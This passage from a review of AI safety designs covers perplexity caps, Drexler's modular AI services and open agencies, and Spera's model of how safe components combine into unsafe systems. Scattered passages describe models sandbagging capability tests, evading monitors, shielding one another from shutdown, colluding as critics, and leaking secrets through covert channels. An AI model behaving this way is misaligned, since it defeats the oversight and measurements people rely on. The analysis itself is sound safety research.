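A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If OpenAI had adopted a limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023, it could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025.

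In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). On that evidence, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies that could no longer improve their predictors would put more effort into other improvements. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

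A company could also make a strong model look weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any word containing that letter a probability of zero, so a single such word in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick, but might not be able to tell whether a subtler change was legitimate. A company might have good reasons to split text into words differently or to train on a different objective, and either change would alter the score.

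Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while the limit held, researchers could keep finding better training methods that companies were not allowed to use. If a government then lifted the limit, or one company broke it, all these improvements could go into a single model. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even an incomplete limit would provide more time and companies could improve it later. They would prefer it to restrict research on training methods as well.

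The two companies disagree less than this may suggest. Pachocki called for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances made after the first stage of training. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to replace a single cap on loss with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside each company would check the results.

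These measures cover the abilities that perplexity misses, but two of them depend on how a finished model behaves in tests. Such a model might recognise a capability test and underperform on purpose, and the auditors would then conclude that it was below a limit it had already passed. A model that only predicts the next word of a fixed text has little opportunity to do this, although a company can still distort its perplexity score.

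## What is the case for building a general system out of limited parts?

Removing an AI system's knowledge of some subjects, shortening its planning horizon or capping its ability can make it less useful. Some researchers would keep each part of a system limited and deliberately combine the parts to recover that usefulness. For them, the difficulty is choosing which abilities to restore.

Eric Drexler, who came to AI from nanotechnology, has worked on this idea the longest. His proposals have changed a good deal, mainly in what they limit.

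### Specialists that know very little

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts from a bad situation. AI systems can rapidly improve other AI systems, nobody understands what goes on inside them, companies are determined to use them, and nobody has solved alignment. Drexler would give such a system an unusual job, which is to rewrite an AI system to be as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn. (MDL stands for minimum description length, the measure of size.)

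Shrinking the system should remove most of its knowledge, because facts take up space and a good learner can pick them up later, just as a baby starts with no vocabulary but can learn any language. It should also remove plans for acting in the outside world, since these have to contain specific facts about that world. A hostile system might build a plan into parts that the learner needs. Drexler replies that the shrinking process could replace those parts with new, simpler ones, and that nobody has to understand a needlessly complicated part to discard it. This works only if the system doing the shrinking isn't trying to preserve the plan, so he suggests restarting from a copy saved before any such danger arose.

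People would then teach copies of the learner one subject each and record what they taught, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. They would also start every task from the same saved state, so a specialist would retain nothing about its users from earlier tasks. A second round of shrinking could remove the specialists' ability to learn. Specialists would communicate through formal descriptions, such as equations and dimensions, instead of conversation.

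Unlike filtering, which removes one subject from a general model, Drexler's method adds one subject to an almost empty learner. Nobody has produced such a learner. Language models seem to acquire much of their reasoning skill from the same text that supplies their facts, so it isn't clear that anyone could separate the two cleanly enough to build one.

An appendix describes an engineering system built from such specialists. One program chats and sketches with the user, and another turns the result into a physical specification. Inner programs generate designs, simulate them and score them without access to the conversation. A curator stores the best designs in a catalogue, so the system improves with experience even though the specialists retain nothing. Together the programs could discuss an aircraft, design it and learn from the work, but none would have the broad knowledge of the world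 that a dangerous agent needs.

Drexler did not think these techniques could ensure safety by themselves. He warned that someone could combine the same kinds of specialist into a system with "effectively unconstrained" abilities. Planning how to reach a goal includes both circuit design and political strategy, and he saw no sharp line between them. The safety of the whole system therefore depends on which parts people combine and how. Other researchers have since studied this problem mathematically.

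### Services that build other services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) limits the parts' tasks and no longer restricts their knowledge. Drexler calls this version Comprehensive AI Services. In a 2019 summary with the same title, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. The best translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and psychology, but it receives a text, returns a translation and stops. Drexler expects training for quality and efficiency to keep it on task, because any other processing wastes computation.

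A translator, a route planner and a protein model don't together make a general intelligence, because there will always be a task that none of them can do. Drexler proposes adding services that make new services. If a hospital wanted software to read an unusual kind of scan, one service would interpret the request, others would design, train and test a new program, and another would monitor it in use. As Shah explains, making a new service is a task, so a collection that can do it can eventually perform any task. Like an economy, the collection is general because it can develop abilities it doesn't yet have.

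AI research would also become a set of services. These services would produce better training methods, which would produce better services, including better research services. Progress could become very fast without any single system rewriting itself. The services that develop AI would be separate from those that do other work, so a program that designs aircraft, for example, would have no tools for developing AI.

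### How a city would get a bridge

Suppose a city wants a bridge. In the older picture of advanced AI, one agent takes the request, makes a plan, predicts its results and carries it out. Drexler would divide the work. The table applies his 2019 design process to the bridge and adds roles for builders and monitors that he described later.

| Who does it | What they receive | What they produce | What the separation is meant to prevent |
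|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting service | Conversations with officials and residents | A specification of loads, costs and clearance for ships | Designers learning how to persuade particular people |
| Proposing services | The specification | Many different designs | A single plan that nobody can compare with another |
| Criticising services | The designs | Lists of flaws | A designer approving its own work |
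| Predicting services | A design, with data on traffic, soil and materials | Estimates of cost, use and risk | Forecasts slanted towards a favoured design |
| City council | The surviving designs and estimates | A decision | An AI system setting the city's priorities |
| Building services | The chosen design, a budget and a schedule | The bridge | Action without an end or a spending limit |
| Monitoring services | Measurements from the site | Warnings and reports | Builders vouching for themselves |

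A single agent could hide a bad plan because officials would have only its own account of it. In a system of separate services, the plan would also have to get past the critics, the predictors and the council. But this protection works only while the services' information is kept separate. If developers repeatedly retrain the proposing service on the critics' verdicts, it may learn to produce designs whose flaws those critics miss.

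Drexler examines advice in particular detail because an adviser that never acts can still manipulate the people who do. Suppose a design would be worth 10 points to the city and rejecting it would be worth nothing. The council accepts the design half the time if the adviser is frank about its high maintenance costs, and nine times in ten if the adviser hides them in an appendix.

| How developers score the adviser | Frank advice | Costs buried |
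|---|---|---|
| By the expected result | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| By the result, supposing the council accepts | 10 | 10 |

Only the first rule rewards manipulation. The second must assume that the council accepts the design, rather than average over the designs that councils actually accepted. Otherwise an adviser could gain by getting its designs accepted mainly in prosperous years, when any bridge does well. Even when developers apply the second rule properly, it only makes the adviser indifferent between being frank and concealing problems, so the city still needs critics to find the maintenance costs. Drexler adds that competition may undermine this arrangement, because the most popular advisers may be the most seductive.

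### What each service optimises

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents several safety proposals as networks of arrows that show what affects what. A square stands for a decision, and a diamond stands for the quantity the decision-maker tries to increase. Dotted arrows into a square show what the decision-maker knows. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a long chain of squares that all serve the same total reward. In Drexler's model, each service has its own square and diamond, and one service's output can become another's input.

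In the bridge example, the proposing service would be rewarded for its score in engineering simulations, the predictor for its accuracy, and the critic for the number of real flaws it found. None of the services would be rewarded for getting the bridge approved.

The diagram also makes bad incentives easy to spot. If a company rewards the proposing service whenever a council buys its design, the diagram gains an arrow from the council's decision to that service's diamond, which shows that the service can score higher by influencing the council. The predictor could also gain from self-fulfilling forecasts, a problem for Scientist AI too. A forecast of heavy traffic, for example, could lead the city to build wide approach roads that attract the traffic.

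These diagrams treat each service as though it pursues the objective in its diamond, which a trained network may do only roughly. They also show less about the overall system than about the individual services. Everitt and colleagues say that Drexler's model can be seen as a collection of agents, but that the overall system doesn't fit naturally into a framework built around agents.

### Open agencies

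Drexler later adapted the model to large language models and called the result the open agency model. People prompt several generative models with a goal. The models produce many plans, most of which are discarded, and other models criticise the rest. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while monitors report on progress so people can revise the plan.

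In this version, Drexler writes, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A large and extremely capable model could fill any or all of the roles. The 2015 report proposed limiting what a specialist knew, and the 2019 report proposed limiting its task, but the open agency limits only its role. A model that criticises bridge designs may know how to divert the construction budget, but it can't do so without access to the bank account. The limit is now in the interface rather than the model, so it fails if a careless administrator grants that access.

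David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a more mathematical version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). People and AI systems would together build a formal model of the relevant part of the world and specify what must not happen in it. An AI system would then have to prove that its plan stayed within those bounds. A small, simple program can check a proof, so people would not have to trust the system that wrote it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation written by others, calls the plan an entirely new approach to the hard part of alignment and says it may seem extremely ambitious.

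For the bridge, such a proof might show that the design survives any wind below a certain speed. The proof would be worthless if the model of the riverbed were wrong, and a riverbed is much easier to model than a city full of people. Dalrymple now describes the draft as largely outdated. According to the forum glossary entry *Open Agency Architecture* (2024), the current version is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA.

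Anthony Aguirre also recommends composite systems, in the chapter on tool AI published by Keep The Future Human. Some components could be opaque, but none would be close to AGI, and only the whole would be both general and highly capable. Aguirre says the whole would also be "strictly controllable". People must be closely involved and make the important decisions themselves, and wherever the system acts alone, its makers must supply a guarantee that states the probability of failure and gives a reason to believe that figure. Aguirre would also have the components communicate in ways people can follow, even when a less intelligible method would be more efficient.

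That is stricter than Drexler's open agency, which allows a component to have any level of capability. It describes what a controllable composite would have to achieve, but doesn't show that anyone has achieved it. Aguirre points to software proofs as one way to get guarantees, but says they currently work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

### Would one integrated model do better?

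In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that if Drexler's services are powerful, they are hard to make safe one by one, and if they are weak, they are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a single agent.

Many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, when Ngo wrote about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service would hold the impression and hand it to another that wrote the essay. Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, but not to modules themselves. Without that requirement, he pointed out, the lobes of the human brain would count as services, and the person they make up could still be dangerous.

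The alternative is end-to-end training, in which one network learns every step from the raw input to the final answer. Shah thought services would arrive first because they need less computing power, but that a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it. Integrated methods had already outperformed modular ones in computer vision and language. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) makes the same case, citing the success of GPT-4 and Gemini, but argues that modular models are also worth developing because integrated ones are opaque.

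The economist Robin Hanson replied to both critics in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few gigantic firms, and Hanson thought people worried about a single giant AI were making a similar mistake. A firm tends to make for itself whatever needs close coordination or is hard to describe in a contract, and to buy the rest. Without such reasons to be big, a firm is usually more efficient when it is small. Hanson also noted that the best machine learning systems already had a lot of internal structure, and he expected broader systems to need more.

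Hanson's comparison helps predict which tasks will stay separate. An engineer can hand over the loads on a bridge as a list of numbers, so a separate service could check them. It is harder to specify whether the bridge suits the old town, and the designer may need to judge that throughout the design process. Ngo's essay is more like the second case.

Language models have since given companies a strong reason to build one large system instead of many small ones. Suppose a specialist costs 10 units to train, while a general model costs 500 units plus 1 for each task it learns. The general model becomes cheaper at 56 tasks, and at 100 tasks it costs 600 units, compared with 1,000 for the specialists. Companies have far more than 100 uses for AI. Drexler's 2019 report listed translation, speech recognition and search as typical separate services, but one model now does much of this work.

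The products built on these models are still modular, since companies connect the models to search engines, databases, program code and other models. In the newsletter *AI Prospects* (2025), Drexler wrote that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) used 14 methods to combine language models released by academic researchers. These methods included routing each question to a suitable model and having models debate. The paper presents the results as a proof of concept that modular systems can rival ones developed centrally. The components were all language models, so the results are better evidence for combining models from many sources than for combining narrow specialists.

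People who have to show that a system is safe may find modularity worth some loss of performance. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, proved that designers can soundly split a system's security problem into separate objectives for helpfulness and harmlessness. They suggest a modular approach for anyone who wants measurable security. A company that doesn't have to measure security gains much less from modularity. Aguirre accepts that modular systems may take more engineering effort than one huge network, but argues that legal caps on computation would make them the practical choice.

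### Could the services work together against people?

Dividing the work between proposers and critics doesn't make the system safer if the critics help the proposers hide flaws. Drexler thinks such collusion would need peculiar and fragile conditions, which designers can avoid. They can train the services in different ways, reward critics for finding flaws, and erase each critic's memory after a job so that it can't return a favour. He also argues that adding more AI systems makes collusion harder, because any one of them might expose it, as in large human conspiracies.

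The argument depends on the services being different. Yet a company can easily fill every role with copies of one model, and models from different companies learn from much the same text. The services may therefore make the same mistakes even without colluding. Suppose each of three critics misses one flaw in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one flaw in a thousand. But if half of each critic's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about one flaw in twenty, and adding a hundred more critics with the same blind spot won't lower that rate much.

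Deliberate cooperation between models is also more plausible than it was in 2019. In the experiments that Bengio cited, AI systems shielded one another from shutdown. This suggests that designers can't assume models will act as rivals, though it doesn't show that critics would conceal a proposer's mistakes.

### Can people approve things quickly enough?

Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved. They can take part in each step, set goals and assess results, or watch for trouble and intervene. Only the first necessarily slows the work down. A proposing service could test a thousand bridge designs in an afternoon with nobody watching, and the council could then spend a month choosing among the best three.

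He expects people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in financial trading and missile defence, but to keep control of strategy. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders would gain little by letting it choose and would take on more risk.

Peter McCluskey, whose review Hanson quotes, was less sure. If people had to check every part of a plan for curing cancer, the cure might arrive hours or months later than with a single agent. He had not found a case where he expected delay to give people a strong reason to use an agent, but he found this one unsettlingly close. Drexler's discussion of biomedical research contains a partial answer. Law and medical ethics already require people to oversee experiments on patients, so a single agent would face many of the same delays unless it broke the rules.

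Ngo expected competition to push companies to combine narrow AI systems. Once a chief executive can't improve on one system's strategy, or on another system's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep that executive. It might then join its narrow systems together and give the combined system an unlimited goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and, according to Ngo, considered it more relevant than other threats.

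So far both have been partly right. The agents now on sale need little step-by-step approval, but boards and governments haven't formally handed over their largest decisions. Still, formal authority may mean little if the council sees only three designs and has no independent way to learn what was wrong with the other 997.

*Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, drew a more reassuring conclusion from Drexler's report. It expected that human researchers would still combine the results of AI research services, and that automating every part would be an eccentric project and nobody's first choice. That expectation looks much too confident now that AI companies are discussing how to measure how much AI is speeding up their own research.

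### Could the collection behave as an agent?

Drexler and Shah point out that a group of services need not have a clear objective, even if each service in it does. For example, suppose three services each rank three bridges, A, B and C, and choose between them by majority vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost service | A | B | C |
| Safety service | B | C | A |
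| Traffic service | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences are circular, so no single score could describe what it is trying to maximise.

But something has to decide which services to call and in what order, and the order can change the result. If the group votes on bridge B against bridge C and then puts the winner against A, A wins. If it starts with A against B and then brings in C, C wins. Whoever sets the order can make any of the three bridges win. Ngo similarly objected that combining services for new tasks would take planning and a broad understanding of the world. An overseeing service trained to combine services over long projects might use all the others to pursue a goal of its own. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into smaller services too, which again raises the question of whether the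 divided version could compete.

A service can also produce a dangerous plan without having a dangerous goal. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why a bounded planning service, told to cure cancer, couldn't return a plan that deceived people or even killed them all. Shah replied that only the plan would then be deceptive, not the service. Shah thought this should be easier to deal with, because people could inspect the plan and ask for a less literal reading of the request, but admitted not knowing exactly why. But Wei Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry who sent plans straight to machines without anyone reading them first.

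Wei Dai also asked why someone wouldn't assemble the services into an agent as soon as they could. Drexler accepts that people could do this, but expects others to have built strong defences by then, with help from advisory and security services. Wei Dai doubted that there would be time, because the services needed to build the defences would also be enough to build the agent. The design doesn't settle this, because the outcome depends on who gets access to the services first and whether anyone can stop people from combining them dangerously.

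### What language models have changed

Some of Drexler's assumptions have held up well. Developers usually train a language model and then run it with its parameters fixed, which separates learning from use, as he recommended. The parts of a composite system often exchange ordinary text, which people can read more easily than a network's internal signals. He also expected strong models that had no goals of their own, and a model trained only to predict text comes close to that.

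Each of these now needs a qualification. A scaffold can save notes from one task and supply them to the next, which undoes the memory control in the 2015 design even though the model's parameters never change. Shah had raised a similar worry, that a trained system with access to outside memory might plan in ways its training never directly shaped. Drexler also notes that a model with no goals can still imitate characters that have them.

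Language models fit the assumption of limited parts least well. Drexler's article on role architectures describes one model's ability to readily play many roles as an advantage. That ability does help in building useful systems, but it also makes the roles easy to change. A bridge critic built to the 2015 design would have very little knowledge of anything but structures, whoever gave it instructions, while a language model in the same role can become a planner when someone rewrites a few lines of its prompt.

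## When do safe parts make an unsafe whole?

In the doctor's practice, one component could read private records and another could send messages. Each was safe alone, but together they could leak a record. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes such failures with a small logical model.

### Capabilities and rules

In the model, each capability is a point, and a rule says that certain capabilities together enable another. The practice needs three points and one rule:

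{read, send} → disclose

The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that A makes reachable. The computation starts with A, adds whatever is enabled by rules whose preconditions are all present, and repeats that step until it adds nothing new. Spera illustrates this with a travel assistant that starts with two capabilities and reaches twelve.

| Round | New capabilities | What enables them |
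|---|---|---|
| Start | Interpret the request, look up the customer's profile | |
| 1 | Search flights, search hotels, check visa rules | The interpreted request |
| 2 | Find the best price | The profile and both searches |
| 3 | Book a flight | The price and the visa check |
| 3 | Book a hotel | The price |
| 4 | Issue an itinerary | Both bookings |
| 4 | Offer insurance | The flight booking |
| 4 | Suggest local activities | The hotel booking |
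| 5 | Offer a discounted package | Both bookings and the insurance |

A program can do this quickly by counting each rule's unmet preconditions. Each new capability lowers the count for every rule that requires it, and a rule takes effect when its count reaches zero. For n capabilities and m rules with at most k preconditions each, the running time grows in proportion to n + mk.

### The proof

Call a set of capabilities safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. In the practice, only "disclose" is forbidden.

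- cl({read}) = {read}, because the only rule also needs "send".
- cl({send}) = {send}, because the only rule also needs "read".
- cl({read, send}) = {read, send, disclose}.

The first two sets are safe and their union isn't, which completes the proof that joining safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

Safe parts cannot make an unsafe whole if every rule has a single precondition. Any capability that A and B can reach together was either there at the start or can be traced back, one capability at a time, to a single starting capability. That starting capability belongs to A or to B, so one of them could have reached the result alone. In symbols, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and the union of two safe sets is safe. Spera states this equation only for closures that don't overlap, but the argument doesn't need that condition.

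Even when some rules have several preconditions, two safe components stay safe together if, for every rule whose preconditions they can jointly meet, one of them could already meet all of those preconditions alone. An engineer who knows the rules therefore only has to look for rules whose preconditions the two components can meet together but neither can meet alone.

Rules of this kind are Horn clauses, and Spera's method for computing the closure rests on a 1976 result by Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how people gain access by combining permissions, and claims only the first formal proof for combinations of AI capabilities. Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for database queries, so engineers can use existing database methods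 to update a safety check when someone adds a tool, without redoing the whole check.

### How common are joint preconditions?

Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found joint dependencies in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval: 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in the 500 records from the ToolBench collection and 36.5% in the 400 from TaskBench.

For ToolBench, a program marked a joint dependency when a group of capabilities came before another capability and no chain of single-precondition rules could account for it. Two people also labelled a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand, and their agreement was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. TaskBench already included graphs of which tools depended on which.

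The automatic method could miscount, since a tool that runs after two others may have needed only one of them. Spera acknowledges this and notes that the same team processed both collections. Results for two more collections were still pending. *Capability Safety as Datalog* attributes the 42.6% figure to a telecom deployment, which contradicts the original paper and is probably a mistake.

Most joint dependencies are harmless, such as an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking. The figure shows that the kind of rule behind these failures is common, but not how often such rules lead to harm.

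Spera also reports that when tools responded at different speeds, a simple planner started steps too early in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies. Starting a step before its inputs are ready is a scheduling error, and the result need not be forbidden, though the Datalog paper treats these cases as safe sets that jointly reach something forbidden.

Security testing gives more direct evidence of harm. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. The testers used fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically varied inputs, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities. Of these, 302 (82.7%) appeared only when several tools ran, so testing the tools one at a time would have missed them. The share may differ in other software.

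### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that together reach a forbidden result, but no longer do if any one is removed. In the practice, {read, send} is one. Every unsafe set contains at least one minimal unsafe set, which can be found by removing capabilities one at a time, as long as the rest stay unsafe, until no more can be removed.

A possible defence, then, is to withhold at least one member of every minimal unsafe set. Suppose these sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, d}.

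| Withheld | Unsafe sets that remain |
|---|---|
| a | {b, c} |
| b | {a, d} |
| c | {a, b} and {a, d} |
| d | {a, b} and {b, c} |
| a and b | None |

Withholding only one is not enough, but withholding a and b works, as does withholding a and c, or b and d. The designer can choose whichever pair is least useful.

The defence also qualifies Spera's conclusion that the failure is structural and "cannot be patched by better component design". That is true if each component may lack a different capability, as in the practice. But if every component lacks both a and b, so does any combination of them, and no combination can reach the forbidden result. Inspectors could then check the components one at a time. However, nobody could use a or b, and the practice wanted both to read records and to send messages.

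The defence also requires a complete list of minimal unsafe sets, and it is easy to leave some out. In *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), Spera applies the model to customer service at a telephone company, which forbids its AI agents to export account data in bulk or change a customer's payments. The paper lists two minimal unsafe sets: reading bills combined with reading payment details, which together enable a bulk export, and the ability to change payments. It then describes three agents, for billing, service and payments, as individually safe.

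By the paper's own rules, none of the three agents is safe on its own. Each can interpret a customer's request and look up the customer. Interpreting requests enables an agent to read bills, and combining that ability with customer lookup enables it to read payment details, so each agent can reach the bulk export alone. The published list of unsafe capability sets should also include interpreting requests with looking up customers, interpreting requests with reading payment details, and the bulk export itself. A gate that compared the agents' starting capabilities with the published list would approve all three.

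The error is in the example and doesn't affect the theorem. But the example has only twelve capabilities and six rules, and its author was looking for this kind of failure.

### Two claims that fail

Spera also claims that capability gains show diminishing returns, meaning that a new capability adds less to a system that already has more. The practice is a counterexample. "Read" alone gives a closure of size 1, as does "send", but together they give a closure of size 3. "Send" therefore adds one capability to an empty system but two to a system that can already read.

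The proof uses a theorem about rank, which is roughly the number of independent members in a set. Rank has diminishing returns, but the size of a closure is a different quantity.

Spera uses the claim to guarantee that a greedy method, which always takes the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. That guarantee can fail if p and q each add only themselves but together enable 100 more capabilities, while x and y each add themselves and one more. A greedy method with two choices takes x and y and gains 4, while p and q would have gained 102. An auditor who ranked capabilities this way would put p and q last, even though they are the most important pair.

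The other claim, that checking whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, is wrong unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Nobody knows a fast method for any problem proven to be coNP-complete, and finding one would prove that P = NP, but this check has a simple, fast method. It computes the closure of the full set to see whether it reaches something forbidden, then does the same for the set with each member removed in turn. The set is minimally unsafe if the full set is unsafe and every reduced set is safe. For ten capabilities, that takes eleven closures. The Datalog paper repeats the coNP-completeness claim.

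Listing every minimal unsafe set can be hard because there may be so many. Suppose a forbidden result takes 20 steps, and each step has its own two tools, either of which can perform it. Those 40 tools form 2^20 = 1,048,576 minimal unsafe sets. Blocking them all is still simple, since withholding both tools for any one step prevents the result. In less regular cases, finding the smallest group of capabilities to withhold is a well-known hard problem.

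### Searching for unknown rules

If someone has written down all the rules, checking a system takes a single closure computation. Without the rules, testers have to try combinations. With 50 capabilities, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples. At one minute per test, the pairs take about 20 hours, the triples about two weeks, and the 230,300 groups of four more than five months.

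Testing only the pairs would miss some real failures. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose software keeps updating their memory, instructions, skills and tools. In the paper's illustration, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. An existing rule lets the group use any stored account. Either update alone is harmless, but together they let Bob use the account.

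The researchers ran an agent in four versions: with no updates, with each of two updates alone, and with both. None of the updates was designed as an attack. They counted a failure only if the first three versions were safe, the agent could still do its task with either update alone, and the record of the run showed that the combination caused the harm. When they tested three updates together, all seven smaller combinations, including the one with no updates, also had to pass.

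| Test suite | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The 18 unsafe triples are the strongest part of this evidence, because a tester who had approved every update and every pair would have approved the triples too. The rates are less informative. They differ widely between suites, partly because of how the researchers chose the combinations, and all come from one language model, Qwen3-32B.

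The number of combinations also grows as an agent accumulates updates. With ten versions of each of three kinds of component, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 ways to combine one version each from two or three kinds. Adding one more version of a single kind adds 120. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose checking each combination when an agent is about to use it.

### What the model leaves out

Spera's theorem shows that safe sets can combine into an unsafe one if the right rule exists. But nobody has a complete list of the rules for the dangers that matter most, including which combinations of skills would let an AI system escape human control. If a list leaves out a rule, the closure computed from it may look safe when the system isn't.

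The result also depends on how finely someone divides the capabilities. Almost every office has software that can read private files and software that can send email, so the rule {read, send} → disclose would count nearly every office as unsafe. A better model adds a third precondition, "connect". Under that model, the practice can safely keep both programs as long as it doesn't connect them and no receptionist copies private information from one to the other.

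Capabilities in the model are either present or absent, so it can't accurately represent a tool that succeeds one time in ten. *Capability Safety as Datalog* acknowledges that the model doesn't cover capabilities that are uncertain, that people can revoke, or whose meaning depends on context.

The model also cannot represent a safeguard. In the model, adding a capability never shrinks the closure, so removing one never makes a safe system unsafe. Spera concludes that nobody needs to repeat the safety check when an agent leaves a group. Skipping the check would be a mistake if the departing agent had been screening outgoing messages for private data.

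### Security properties that survive composition

Security researchers faced a similar problem with computers that held both secret and public data. They wanted to check each component separately and know that the whole system would not leak secrets. Their best-known requirement is noninterference, which means that nothing a public user sees may depend on secret input.

*Hypercontracts* (2021) shows why noninterference is harder to check than an ordinary rule. Suppose a system outputs 0 when the secret is 0 and 1 when the secret is 1, with the same public input both times. Neither run reveals a problem by itself, but comparing them shows that the output changed with the secret. An inspector therefore has to consider all the runs a system could produce together, rather than checking each one separately.

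*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts Daryl McCullough's 1987 result that components can each satisfy noninterference and still form a system that doesn't. It also describes a short program by Wittbold and Johnson in which a secret can escape through what looks like noise. In each round, the program picks a random bit x, shows it to the secret side, and receives a bit y in return. It then publishes x XOR y, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. If the secret side chooses y without using x, the published bit is random.

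If a component attached on the secret side sets y to x XOR m, where m is a secret bit, the program publishes x XOR (x XOR m), which always equals m. The public side then receives the exact secret, even though the program's own behavior hasn't changed.

This leak uses a feedback loop, in which the program sends output to the component and receives its reply. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that composition without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a way to preserve it with feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared several related properties, including these three.

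| Property | What it requires | Survives in a chain? | Survives feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any secret activity could accompany any public activity | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Erasing all secret activity from a possible run leaves another possible run | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised noninterference | Any secret input could accompany any public activity | Yes | Depends on the system |

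The answers apply when all the components satisfy the same property. Separability is the strictest of the three, since it makes the secret and public sides behave like unconnected machines. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) proposed restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information and also survives when components are combined.

A system can be secure even when nobody has proved anything about its parts. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, notes that a system automatically satisfies most such security properties if no physical connection joins the components that handle secrets to those that serve the public.

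Properties that hold however components are connected may place overly strict requirements on each component. *Applying noninterference to composition of systems* (Shi, McDermid and Moffett, 1993) therefore takes the actual connections into account, using conditions on what each component relies on and what it guarantees. Engineers call these conditions an assume-guarantee contract. The components are compatible if each one's assumptions follow from what the others guarantee.

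In the doctor's practice, the mailer might guarantee that every email contains only a fixed reminder with a date and time, assuming that whatever chooses the appointment can't access medical records. The assumption holds if a separate calendar program chooses it, and the emails then reveal nothing about the records. But if the component that reads records chooses the appointment, the assumption fails, and that component could encode information from the records in the date and time. With 365 days and 32 times a day, it could send any of 11,680 messages, enough to identify one diagnosis from a long list. The mailer would still send only a fixed reminder with a date and time, but the system as a whole would no longer satisfy noninterference.

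Weaker requirements are easier to enforce, but a system built from parts that meet them may not meet them itself. Several practical programming tools enforce a version of noninterference that ignores whether a program stalls. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each meet this requirement but be insecure when they run side by side. For example, one program might stall if the secret is 0 and otherwise print 0, while the other stalls if the secret is 1 and otherwise prints 1. Alone, each program prints either its one digit or nothing, which the requirement allows. Together, they always print the opposite of the secret.

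These methods are hard to apply to AI agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents as working in a loop, with each tool's result feeding into the model's next step, so proofs that assume no feedback don't cover an ordinary agent. Engineers also cannot yet prove that a large language model will ignore a secret it has read. Any guarantee that the secret won't leak has to come from the code around the model, which can keep the secret out of the prompt or block the tools that would send it out.

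## Do combined systems gain abilities that none of their parts has?

In the closure model, two capabilities can together enable a third that neither enables alone. This result is purely logical, and only experiments can show how much real AI systems gain when someone combines them.

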